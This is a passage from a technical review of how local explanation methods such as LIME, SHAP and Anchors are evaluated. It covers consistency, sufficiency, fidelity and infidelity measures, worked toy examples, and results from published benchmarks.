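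If a share $p$ of the inputs with some explanation get "yes", a decoder that guesses "yes" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below 1/2. True consistency is therefore at least 0.5 with two labels and at least $1/k$ with $k$ labels. Several of the published scores are below this bound.

Sufficiency is a stricter idea about what an explanation covers. A photograph may contain a zebra and yet have the explanation "contains a baobab tree". If "contains a zebra" justified the label "savannah" elsewhere, this photograph should get that label as well. Write $A(x', \pi)$ if explanation $\pi$ applies to input $x'$. Local sufficiency is then

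$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid A(x', e(x))\bigr),$$

and global sufficiency is again the average. Whether an explanation applies must depend only on the input, not on its label.

An explainer can have perfect consistency without perfect sufficiency. Suppose an explainer for the toy model explains (1,1) by "$x_1 = 1$", (0,1) by "$x_1 = 0$", and both (1,0) and (0,0) by "$x_2 = 0$". Its consistency is 1. But "$x_1 = 1$" is also true of (1,0), for which the model predicts "no", so local sufficiency at (1,1) is 1/2 and global sufficiency is 0.875.

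Sufficiency suits methods that produce rules. Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a condition under which the label rarely changes. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether a person in the Adult census dataset earns more than $50,000. For one 38-year-old farm worker, the rule was that the education level is at most 9. Anchors gave this rule as the explanation for 2,364 people in the test set, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so the estimated local consistency was 1. The rule applied to 7,438 people, of whom 7,049 had that prediction, so the estimated local sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter setting of Anchors added two conditions and raised sufficiency to 0.98, but only 53 people received that longer rule as their explanation.

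### Which attribution methods pass in theory?

SHAP has perfect consistency because of local accuracy. The base value is the same for every input, so two inputs with the same SHAP values have the same output and therefore the same label.

The proof uses no other property of Shapley values. Kernel SHAP passes even when its sampled estimates are poor, because its regression constrains the attributions to sum to the correct total. But the attributions must always explain the same output. A multiclass model has a score for each class, and the total for one class does not necessarily determine which class has the highest score.

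LIME can give the same explanation to inputs with different predictions because its simplified features discard information. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label is "yes" above 0.6. LIME's bin from 0.5 to 0.75 contains inputs with both labels. If LIME explains the "yes" output, it gives every input in that bin the same coefficient, apart from sampling noise.

Dasgupta and colleagues' second counterexample is less convincing. Their model classifies inputs by whether their two features have the same sign or different signs. LIME gives (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) the same explanation, with 0.44 for the second feature and nothing for the first, although the labels differ. The explanations match because LIME explained whichever class the model predicted. A positive second feature favours "same sign" at (2.5, 0.5) and "different signs" at (−2.5, 0.5). If LIME had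 explained "same sign" both times, the second feature's coefficient at (−2.5, 0.5) would have been about −0.44. SHAP would fail in the same way if it explained the predicted class. With independent features that are positive half the time, each feature would get 0.25 at both inputs.

Inputs with the same gradient can also get different predictions. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's output changes with each feature, but not the output itself. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so all inputs share one explanation even when the model predicts different labels for them. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the explanation must also provide the missing constant. This helps only if the constant is the model's output at the explained input. A linear model's intercept is the same everywhere too, so if it were added, all inputs would still share one explanation.

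Measuring sufficiency requires knowing which other inputs an explanation applies to, and attributions do not specify this. The toy model's explanation at (1,1) is "1.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$". If it applies only to inputs with the same SHAP values, sufficiency is the same as consistency. If it applies wherever both features are 1, it covers only copies of the explained input. If it applies wherever $x_1 = 1$, local sufficiency is 1/2. The definition of SHAP gives no reason to prefer one of these readings, so Dasgupta and colleagues assess attributions only for consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) similarly leaves Shapley values out of its analysis because it is unclear which region a set of Shapley values describes and what the set predicts there.

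### Estimating consistency from a sample

If nobody knows how an explainer works, its consistency has to come from data. Take $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from $\mu$. Let $N_\pi$ be the number of them that have explanation $\pi$, and $N_{\pi,y}$ the number that also have label $y$. The estimator is

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl(N_{e(x_i)} > 1\bigr)\,\frac{N_{e(x_i),f(x_i)} - 1}{N_{e(x_i)} - 1}.$$

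For each input, the fraction is the share of other inputs with the same explanation that also have the same label. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 0 if no other input has the same explanation, so an input with a unique explanation counts as a complete failure. For sufficiency, $N_\pi$ counts the inputs to which $\pi$ applies, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

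$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\widehat{M} - m)^2\bigr] \le \frac{4}{n} + \Bigl(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $m$ is the true value, $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that have explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is the share to which it applies. For consistency, the two shares are equal. The first term bounds the random variation. The second bounds the squared bias, which comes from explanations that appear at most once, and this bias always lowers the expected score.

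If the explainer uses $K$ different explanations, then $n \ge K \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon}$ inputs keep the mean squared error of the estimated score below $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of 0.1, this is about 6,800 inputs per explanation. The bound is very conservative. In one experiment, the models were decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was 1. For the largest tree, which had 2,048 leaves, the formula gives 14 million inputs, but the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300.

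No estimator can reliably measure consistency from a sample in which every explanation is different. For example, a model might predict "yes" for half of an infinite set of inputs and "no" for the other half. Explainer A gives each input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. Explainer B pairs each "yes" input with a "no" input and gives both the same explanation, which no other input shares, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely contain no complete pair, so all its explanations will be different under either explainer. There is then no way to tell from the sample which explainer produced it.

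This result depends only on whether explanations are identical, and ignores what they contain. For SHAP values, one can check local accuracy without finding two inputs that share an explanation. If local accuracy holds at every input, then inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction.

### What the experiments measured

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested four explainers on a linear model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. "Top coefficient" highlights the word with the largest coefficient, "first word" highlights the first word, and "all words" highlights the whole review. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

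| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The order is as expected except for "all words", which scores zero because no two reviews are the same, even though its true consistency and sufficiency are 1. The 0.37 for "first word" must also be too low, since true consistency with two labels is at least 0.5. An estimate that low means at least a quarter of the reviews began with a word that began no other review in the sample.

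Dasgupta and colleagues describe uniqueness as the fraction of the test data whose explanations were unique. Their figures make sense if this is the number of different explanations divided by the number of inputs. It cannot be the fraction of inputs whose explanation occurs only once, because half the reviews would then count as zero for "top coefficient", which could not score 0.69.

SHAP values are long decimals that hardly ever repeat exactly, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried coarser versions on gradient-boosted trees for six datasets. Each cell below gives the consistency score, with uniqueness in brackets.

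| Dataset (number of labels) | Unrounded | One decimal | Signs only | Signs of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (2) | 0.0 (1.0) | 0.48 (0.70) | 0.02 (0.99) | 0.39 (0.75) |
| Chess (17) | 0.0 (1.0) | 0.0 (1.0) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.06) |
| Avila (12) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.05 (0.97) | 0.71 (0.21) | 0.58 (0.07) |
| Bank marketing (2) | 0.03 (0.97) | 0.93 (0.09) | 0.49 (0.59) | 0.86 (0.17) |
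| Adult (2) | 0.02 (0.98) | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.89 (0.15) |
| Covtype (7) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.68 (0.36) | 0.13 (0.89) | 0.41 (0.03) |

Unrounded SHAP values have a measured consistency between 0.00 and 0.03, although their theoretical consistency is 1. Rounding to one decimal raises the score to 0.95 on Adult but leaves it at 0.0 on Chess, because nearly every explanation there is still different. Using only the signs of the SHAP values gives 0.33 on Chess, but with a uniqueness of only 0.02, most of these explanations repeat many times. The low score in this case means that the signs do not determine which of the 17 labels a position gets.

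Even the 0.95 score measures the consistency of the rounded explanations, which might be what a user sees on a screen, rather than of SHAP itself. Rounding down can take almost 0.1 off each of Adult's 14 attributions, so their total can fall short of the model's output by up to 1.4, and the proof no longer applies.

High scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. LIME rounded to one decimal scored 0.87 on Bank marketing with a uniqueness of 0.0, so thousands of customers shared very few distinct explanations. If the model predicts "no" for 93% of customers, giving everyone the same blank explanation also scores 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87. Which method scores higher also depends on how the explanations are coded. On Adult, SHAP scores 0.95 and LIME 0.77 with one decimal, but with signs only, SHAP scores 0.68 and LIME 0.77.

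The ranking of explainers can also change with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test set into one group in which about 90% had low incomes and another that was almost evenly split between low and high incomes. They used the same model and the same four explainers on both groups. Anchors had the highest consistency in the mostly low-income group, at 0.934, and SHAP with values rounded to one decimal place had the highest in the balanced group, at 0.885.

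The same explanation can score differently in the two groups. Suppose that in the mostly low-income group it covers nine people with low predicted incomes for every one with a high predicted income, which gives a local average of 0.82. The way the groups were formed makes high earners nine times as frequent, relative to low earners, in the balanced group. If predictions match actual incomes, the explanation therefore covers equal numbers of each there and scores 0.5. An explanation shared only by people with the same predicted label scores 1 in both groups. A consistency score therefore depends on the model, the explainer and the population, so a bank whose customers change would have to measure it again.

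### Explanations that pass without explaining anything

An explainer that only prints the model's label gives no reason for that label, but its consistency is exactly 1 because inputs with the same printout have the same label. For a binary classifier, it produces only two different explanations, so a modest sample is enough to confirm the consistency.

The same trick can be disguised as an attribution. For the toy model, we can assign the whole difference between the output and the base value to $x_1$, which gets 3 at (1,1) and −1 everywhere else, and always assign zero to $x_2$. Consistency is still 1. Swapping the two SHAP values at every input also leaves it at 1, even though the explanation of (1,0) then gives −1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, and the output there is 0 because $x_2 = 0$. The measure depends only on which inputs share an explanation, so it can be 1 even when the numbers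 are attached to the wrong features.

Sufficiency rules out printing the label as the explanation, because one cannot check an input for "yes" without running the model. But it does not rule out repeating the entire input, as "all words" does. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly point out that an explanation that covers only the explained input is never wrong but is worthless, because it adds nothing to the prediction.

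Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a single pair of inputs with the same explanation and different predicted labels proves that the explanation omits something the label depends on. Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. The gradient of a linear model fails the test because it is the same for every input, but it correctly describes the effect of every feature, so it is enough for someone who wants to know how a change in income would affect their score.

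### Later uses

Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024), in *DISCRET*, used consistency as their main measure of faithfulness. Their system estimates how much a treatment would help an individual. It generates a rule that describes the person, finds everyone in a database who satisfies the rule, and computes the estimate from their outcomes. The same rule always retrieves the same people, so consistency is 1 by construction. On six datasets, DISCRET scored between 0.789 and 1.00. Among the explainers applied to a neural network, Shapley values scored between 0.005 and 0.412, and LIME between 0 and 0.182.

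Wu and colleagues conclude that explanations added to a finished model are rarely faithful, but their scores do not establish this for Shapley values. To make explanations repeat across inputs, they kept only the most important features of each attribution and sorted the model's continuous outputs into buckets. Dropping features breaks the sum that guarantees consistency, and explanations that still do not repeat count as zero. The estimator is biased, although they call it unbiased, and this bias is why the error bound has a second term. The bias probably also explains why DISCRET itself scored only 0.789 on a set of satellite images from Uganda, where its true consistency should be 1.

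The sufficiency scores are more useful here because the construction does not guarantee them. Wu and colleagues report them only for methods that produce rules. DISCRET scored 0.9999 on a cancer dataset but 0.104 on the Uganda images, where three of the four other methods scored higher. So a system can apply its own rule with perfect consistency even when the rule poorly indicates the predictions for other images that satisfy it.

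Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extended the approach to explanations that never repeat exactly. In their framework, an explanation is a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model there. An auditor receives a random sample of inputs with their labels and explanations, and checks each explanation against the other sampled inputs in its region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of all inputs, the number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. They prove that this many samples are enough and that, in the worst case, no auditor can succeed with far fewer.

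Such regions can be extremely small. In one example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the inputs. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. An auditor who can query the model directly might avoid this problem by choosing inputs inside the region instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample.

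## How closely does an explanation match the model near the explained input?

A test of prediction consistency doesn't check the numbers in an explanation against the model. A test of local fidelity does. One treats the explanation as a small model of its own, predicts the original model's outputs around the explained input with it, and measures the error. Let $g$ be the function that the explanation defines, $N_x$ a distribution of inputs around $x$, and $\ell$ a loss such as the squared difference. The error is then

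$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N_x}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(z), g(z)\bigr)\bigr],$$

and a small error means high fidelity.

The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood $N_x$, the loss, and how one perturbs $x$. Adding noise to the floor area of a 100 m² house gives areas such as 98 or 103 m². Switching the feature off replaces the area with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average over all houses. The two methods produce very different houses, so an explanation can match the model on one set but not the other.

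### Local fidelity and local accuracy

LIME supplies the function $g$, because its explanation is a surrogate model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that such an explanation may not represent the original model, so one should know the surrogate's fidelity. SHAP supplies one number per feature but no function to evaluate at other inputs. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) constructs one by dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average, and using the result as a slope. For a linear model this recovers the correct coefficient, since the SHAP value is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$.

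For the toy model at (1,1), each slope is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. We compare this with LIME and with feature ablation, a simpler method that switches off one feature at a time and measures how much the output falls. At (1,1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 4. The last three columns give the mean squared error over different sets of inputs.

| Explanation of (1,1) | As a function | At (1,1) only | At (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) | At all four inputs |
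|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | $-1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | $-2 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$ | 0 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Feature ablation | $-4 + 4x_1 + 4x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Feature ablation matches the model exactly when at most one feature changes, but it is the least accurate of the three methods when both can change. LIME has the lowest error over all four inputs because it was fitted to minimise that error.

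SHAP's local accuracy property guarantees zero error only at (1,1). Attributing the whole difference of 3 to $x_1$ would keep the error there at zero but raise the error over all four inputs from 1.5 to 6.

### Accuracy within a radius

For classifiers, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, make the neighbourhood explicit. They draw inputs uniformly from a ball around $x$ and compute

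$$\text{LocalFid}(x) = \operatorname{Acc}_{z \in V_x}\bigl(f(z), g(z)\bigr),$$

where $V_x$ is the ball and Acc is a measure of accuracy. They express its radius as a share of the largest distance between $x$ and any case in the data. Because the ball plays no part in fitting the surrogate, one can test the same explanation at several radii.

They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the surrogate gives a randomly chosen "yes" input a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" input. This is much easier to satisfy than squared error. If the toy model answers "yes" above 2, all three functions in the table rank (1,1) highest and so get a perfect AUC over the four inputs, although their squared errors range from 1 to 4.

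The first test used 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents and a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. For three points in different places, LIME produced boundaries with similar slopes, even though the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. LIME's fidelity was clearly worse at small radii than at large ones. Its local surrogate was therefore closer to a summary of the whole model, which is consistent with the flatness of its default weights.

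Laugel and colleagues tried two remedies. The first tunes the kernel width for each dataset. The second, Local Surrogate, searches outwards from $x$ for the nearest input with a different label, then fits a linear model to samples around that input.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
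| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning helped little except on the half-moons dataset. Local Surrogate did better on every dataset, but AUC can only be computed when the ball contains both labels, which suits a method that samples where the label changes. We also can't be sure how local these scores are, because Laugel and colleagues give the ball's radius as 0.2 in the text and 0.05 in the caption.

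### Removing features and comparing the change

Other measures need no surrogate function. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, reason that if we set some features to a baseline, the output should change in proportion to the attributions of those features. They fix a number of features, draw random sets $S$ of that size, and compute the correlation

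$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar x})\Bigr),$$

where $x_{S \to \bar x}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to their baseline values $\bar x$. A correlation of 1 counts as perfect faithfulness.

A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions. Because every set has the same size, it also stays the same if we add a constant to every attribution. In the toy model at (1,0), with a baseline of 1/2 for both features, removing $x_1$ changes nothing and removing $x_2$ raises the output from 0 to 2. The SHAP values of 0.5 and −1.5 have a correlation of 1 with the drops in output (0 and −2), but attributions of 100 and 98 would too.

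The baseline also matters. If it is 0 for both features, removing either one leaves the output at 0, so there is no correlation to compute. Bhatt and colleagues list several proposals, including the mean of the training data, an input whose output is near zero, and values from a generative model, but do not choose one.

They credit the underlying idea to Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, who in 2019 defined infidelity as an expected squared error:

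$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random vector that we subtract from the input, and $\phi$ contains one slope per feature. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. Attributions of 100 and 98 would now score very badly.

At (1,1) in the toy model, let $I$ switch each feature to 0 with probability 1/2, so that all four inputs are equally likely. Infidelity is 2 for LIME, 1.5 for SHAP and 4 for feature ablation. SHAP has lower infidelity than LIME, although LIME had the smaller surrogate error on the same four inputs. LIME's function is too low by 1 at (1,1) and too high by 1 at (1,0), so it predicts a fall of 2 from (1,1) to (1,0), while the model's output falls by 4. The ordinary surrogate error allows LIME to spread its mistakes evenly over the inputs, whereas infidelity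 measures the error in each predicted change from the explained input.

The same kind of reversal can occur on real data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared LIME and SHAP on tabular data. LIME had higher fidelity, especially on the Adult census data, but SHAP did better on a separate measure of faithfulness on both Adult and a German credit dataset.

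### LIME and SHAP on repeated runs

Amparore and colleagues collected several measures in the software framework LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework). Local fidelity is the F1 score, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels that runs from 0 to 1, computed on inputs sampled as in LIME. Local concordance is $\max(0, 1 - |f(x) - g(x)|)$ at the explained input alone, with only the $K$ most important features kept in the explanation. Reiteration similarity compares the features selected in repeated runs. It is the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs of runs. Two lists of four features with three in common score 3/5.

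In one example, a random forest used ten features to estimate a 0.72 probability that a person was a frequent consumer of caffeine. Amparore and colleagues explained this prediction 50 times each with LIME and SHAP, keeping four features. LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762, compared with 0.375 for SHAP. SHAP matched the model better at the input itself, with a concordance of 0.949 against 0.78 for LIME, but it was still not exact, since its four largest contributions gave 0.67 instead of 0.72.

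Amparore and colleagues warn that their fidelity measure may favour LIME, because LIME minimises its error on the same kind of neighbourhood. Converting SHAP values into slopes could also hurt SHAP, so the 0.375 may partly reflect the conversion. If SHAP averages over several background cases, a feature close to its mean can still have a sizeable SHAP value, and dividing that value by the tiny distance from the mean produces an enormous slope.

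SHAP selected the same four features in all 50 runs, while LIME's selection varied. This is a fairer comparison than Honegger's identity test, which LIME failed because of differences in the last decimal. But SHAP's advantage came from the small number of features. By default, the software evaluates at most $2F + 2{,}048$ subsets for $F$ features, which is enough to cover all 1,024 subsets of ten features but not all subsets of 12 or more.

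Amparore and colleagues repeated the comparison on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, with six types of model and 100 inputs per setting. SHAP's explanations became unstable there too, and the researchers concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. The type of model also mattered. On the caffeine data, both methods had very low fidelity for a neural network and a support vector classifier, and keeping more features hardly raised it.

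### Eight methods, each with its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why the ranking changes so easily. They define local function approximation as choosing the function in a simple class $\mathcal{G}$ that has the smallest expected loss in a neighbourhood of the input. They prove that eight well-known methods do this with linear functions and differ only in the neighbourhood and loss they use.

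| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla gradients | $x$ plus noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | $x$ times a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | $x$ times a factor that approaches 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | $x$ with random features off, exponential weights | Outputs |
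| Kernel SHAP | $x$ with random features off, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | $x$ with one feature off | Changes in output |

For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the proof mostly restates their definitions. The result is less obvious for gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input without explicitly fitting a surrogate. But this average gives exactly the slopes $w$ of the linear surrogate that minimises $\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \rVert^2$, where $\xi$ is the noise. This is because the best constant approximation to a varying quantity, in squared error, is its mean.

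Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this view. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{z} \ell\bigl(f(z), g(z)\bigr)$$

be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple function can achieve over all inputs. Then for every explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. To prove it, take the input where the explanation's loss is greatest. The loss there cannot be below $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because no function in the class has a smaller worst case. Then draw the new neighbourhood so that it runs from $x$ to this input.

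The toy model shows where the bound comes from. For any linear function $g$,

$$g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0,$$

while the same expression for $f$ equals 4. The errors at the four inputs, taken with these signs, therefore add up to 4, and at least one of them must have a size of 1 or more. LIME's surrogate is off by exactly 1 everywhere, so it attains the bound. Feature ablation has no error at three of the inputs and an error of 4 at the last.

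The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from the explained input. The proof uses the worst input anywhere in the model's domain, and a bank may not care that an explanation of one applicant fails for an applicant with a hundred times the income. The theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that works in every neighbourhood of a reasonable size. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

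Han and colleagues tested whether attribution methods recover a linear model. They trained a linear regression with 20 features on World Health Organization life expectancy data and explained 100 of its predictions. SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients returned the model's coefficients, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input returned the coefficients multiplied by the feature values.

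Much of the difference between gradient methods and methods that switch features off is a difference in units. If a linear model adds €3,000 per square metre, a gradient method gives 3,000 for a house of 100 m², and a method that sets the area to zero gives 300,000. A reader who knows which method was used can convert between the two. The difference is more serious for $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 0 whether the feature is on ($x = 1$) or off ($x = 0$). A method that only compares these two states assigns the feature no effect, although the output changes as soon as $x$ moves away from 1.

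In the last experiment, Han and colleagues used a neural network for the same life-expectancy data and perturbed the features that each explanation ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the output. When they set the features to zero, the methods that switch features off or scale them down did best. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. They found the same pattern for the highest-ranked features and for a dataset of home-equity loan applications. A benchmark that uses one kind of perturbation therefore partly measures how closely each method resembles that perturbation.

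### A measure without perturbed inputs

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general objection to any measure that scores an explanation by its error on artificial inputs around $x$. One can always compute the attributions that minimise this error and call the procedure an explanation method, which then gets the best score by definition. In the toy example, infidelity is lowest, at 1.33, when the slope is 8/3 for each feature. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) adds that a suitable choice of perturbation can make a common removal measure reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly.

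Their alternative, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), uses only real cases and the labels that the model gives them:

1. For each case, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar to it in those features alone.
3. Predict the model's label for the case from the model's labels for these neighbours.
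4. Report the share of cases for which the prediction is right.

If an explanation names features that matter, cases that resemble each other in those features should mostly get the same label.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that hide discrimination, built using an earlier attack. These models base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, when given realistic inputs. They switch to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that feature appears in the explanation. Because the builders know which attribute the models use on realistic inputs, a good measure should give a higher score to explanations that identify it.

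They compared AXE with two removal measures on ten such models. The first, the prediction gap on important features, is how much perturbing the top features changes the output, and it should be large. The second is the same measure for unimportant features, and it should be small. AXE scored the true explanation higher for all ten models. The gap on important features failed for three models, and the gap on unimportant features failed for seven. For a credit model built to fool LIME, the gap on important features was larger for the harmless feature (0.148) than for the attribute that the model actually used (0.032). The AXE scores were 0.68 and 1.00, respectively.

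This test suited AXE because each model based its decisions on a single attribute and each explanation named a single feature. AXE uses only real cases, so, like observational SHAP values, it can credit a feature that the model ignores. If two features are always equal in the data and the model uses only one of them, naming the other gives the same neighbours and the same score.

The signs and sizes of attributions affect the AXE score only through the ranking. Scores for single predictions are coarse. With $k = 5$, each neighbour changes the score by 0.2, and for one diabetes prediction SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. The published algorithm doesn't exclude a case from its own neighbours, which would raise every score, especially for small $k$.

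### A benchmark on 32 datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of this kind in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets, and explained predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Where possible, they chose five cases per class that all three models had classified correctly and five that all three had misclassified.

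They sorted the results by how accurate the model was and by whether the predictions were right. The table gives the range of the mean scores across these groups. (Pereira and colleagues print the faithfulness estimate with its sign reversed. Here higher is better.)

| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate, higher is better | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
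| Selectivity, lower is better | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity, lower is better | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation clearly scores highest on the faithfulness estimate, which perturbs features and checks whether the output changes in line with their attributions. Feature ablation computes its attributions in nearly the same way, and Pereira and colleagues explain its high scores by this similarity. On selectivity, which removes features in order of importance and tracks the output, the three methods are practically indistinguishable.

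The same problem can make a measure useless for telling explanations apart. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity of about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME on an XGBoost model, whether the test removed the top 3 features or 82 features.

Average sensitivity is the mean change in an explanation after small changes to the input. Kernel SHAP looks much less stable than LIME here, but the settings may be responsible. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation, and their datasets had 93 features on average and up to 1,776. A regression cannot determine more than 200 attributions from 200 samples, and the estimates are still noisy with somewhat fewer features. LIME's kernel width was only 0.1, which may have been narrow enough to push its coefficients towards zero. Coefficients near zero would make an explanation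 stable but unfaithful, as LIME's was in many groups.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on dataset complexity than on model accuracy. Their tables show a weak link between explanation quality and accuracy. The effect of complexity is harder to separate from that of the fixed sample size of 200, which becomes less adequate with each added feature.

### Language models

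The same test works for large language models. The features are the words, sentences or documents of the prompt, and masking switches them off. One fits an explanation to the outputs for some maskings and checks how well it predicts the outputs for others, so that the explanation cannot score well by fitting noise.

For such models, researchers have measured how much fidelity improves when the explanation can include interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the important ones. It uses a Fourier decomposition, which writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. For the toy model, this is the formula with a mean, two separate effects and an interaction. A thousand features have 166 million possible three-way interactions, too many to test individually. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and finds them with techniques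 from coding theory, the study of recovering messages from noisy signals.

SPEX handles more than 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues report that it was significantly more faithful than other methods on three datasets, covering sentiment and two kinds of question answering. They warn that it can fail if many interactions are important.

*ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX, reconstructed model outputs about 20% more faithfully than attributions without interactions on four datasets, and needed a tenth of SPEX's model calls. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cites the same 20% advantage in its assessment of SPEX on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents. Interactions plausibly matter there, since one document may be useless without another.

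In the toy model, the output has a variance of 3 over the four inputs and LIME's surrogate leaves an error of 1, so the surrogate explains two thirds of the variance. Adding the interaction term explains all of it, an improvement of 50%. A gain of 20% therefore suggests that single-feature attributions miss a real part of what these models do with a prompt, but it doesn't show how much remains unexplained after adding interactions. All of these scores describe the model's response to prompts with pieces missing, which may differ from its response to a rewritten prompt.

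*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* raises a further problem with the HotpotQA results. The evaluation checked whether the interactions made sense by comparing them with the supporting facts that human annotators marked. The annotators marked a set of words without indicating which words work together, so their marks could not confirm that an interaction was correct.

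## Do the methods find the right features when the answer is known?

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model simple enough to understand without it, instead of testing the method by perturbing inputs. They build or train a model whose formula shows what each feature contributes, let the method query it as a black box, and compare the method's attributions with the contributions in the formula.

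### What counts as the true contribution

A feature's contribution can be defined in several ways, even when the model's complete formula is known. Suppose a model adds the square of a feature to its output. The feature is −3 for the explained input, and its square averages 4 over the data. The squared term adds 9 to the output compared with a feature value of zero, and 5 compared with the average case. SHAP gives 5. A gradient method gives the slope at −3, which is −6, and gradient × input multiplies that slope by the feature's value to give 18. None of these numbers is wrong, but whoever designs a test has to choose one as the correct answer, and that choice favours the methods that compute it.

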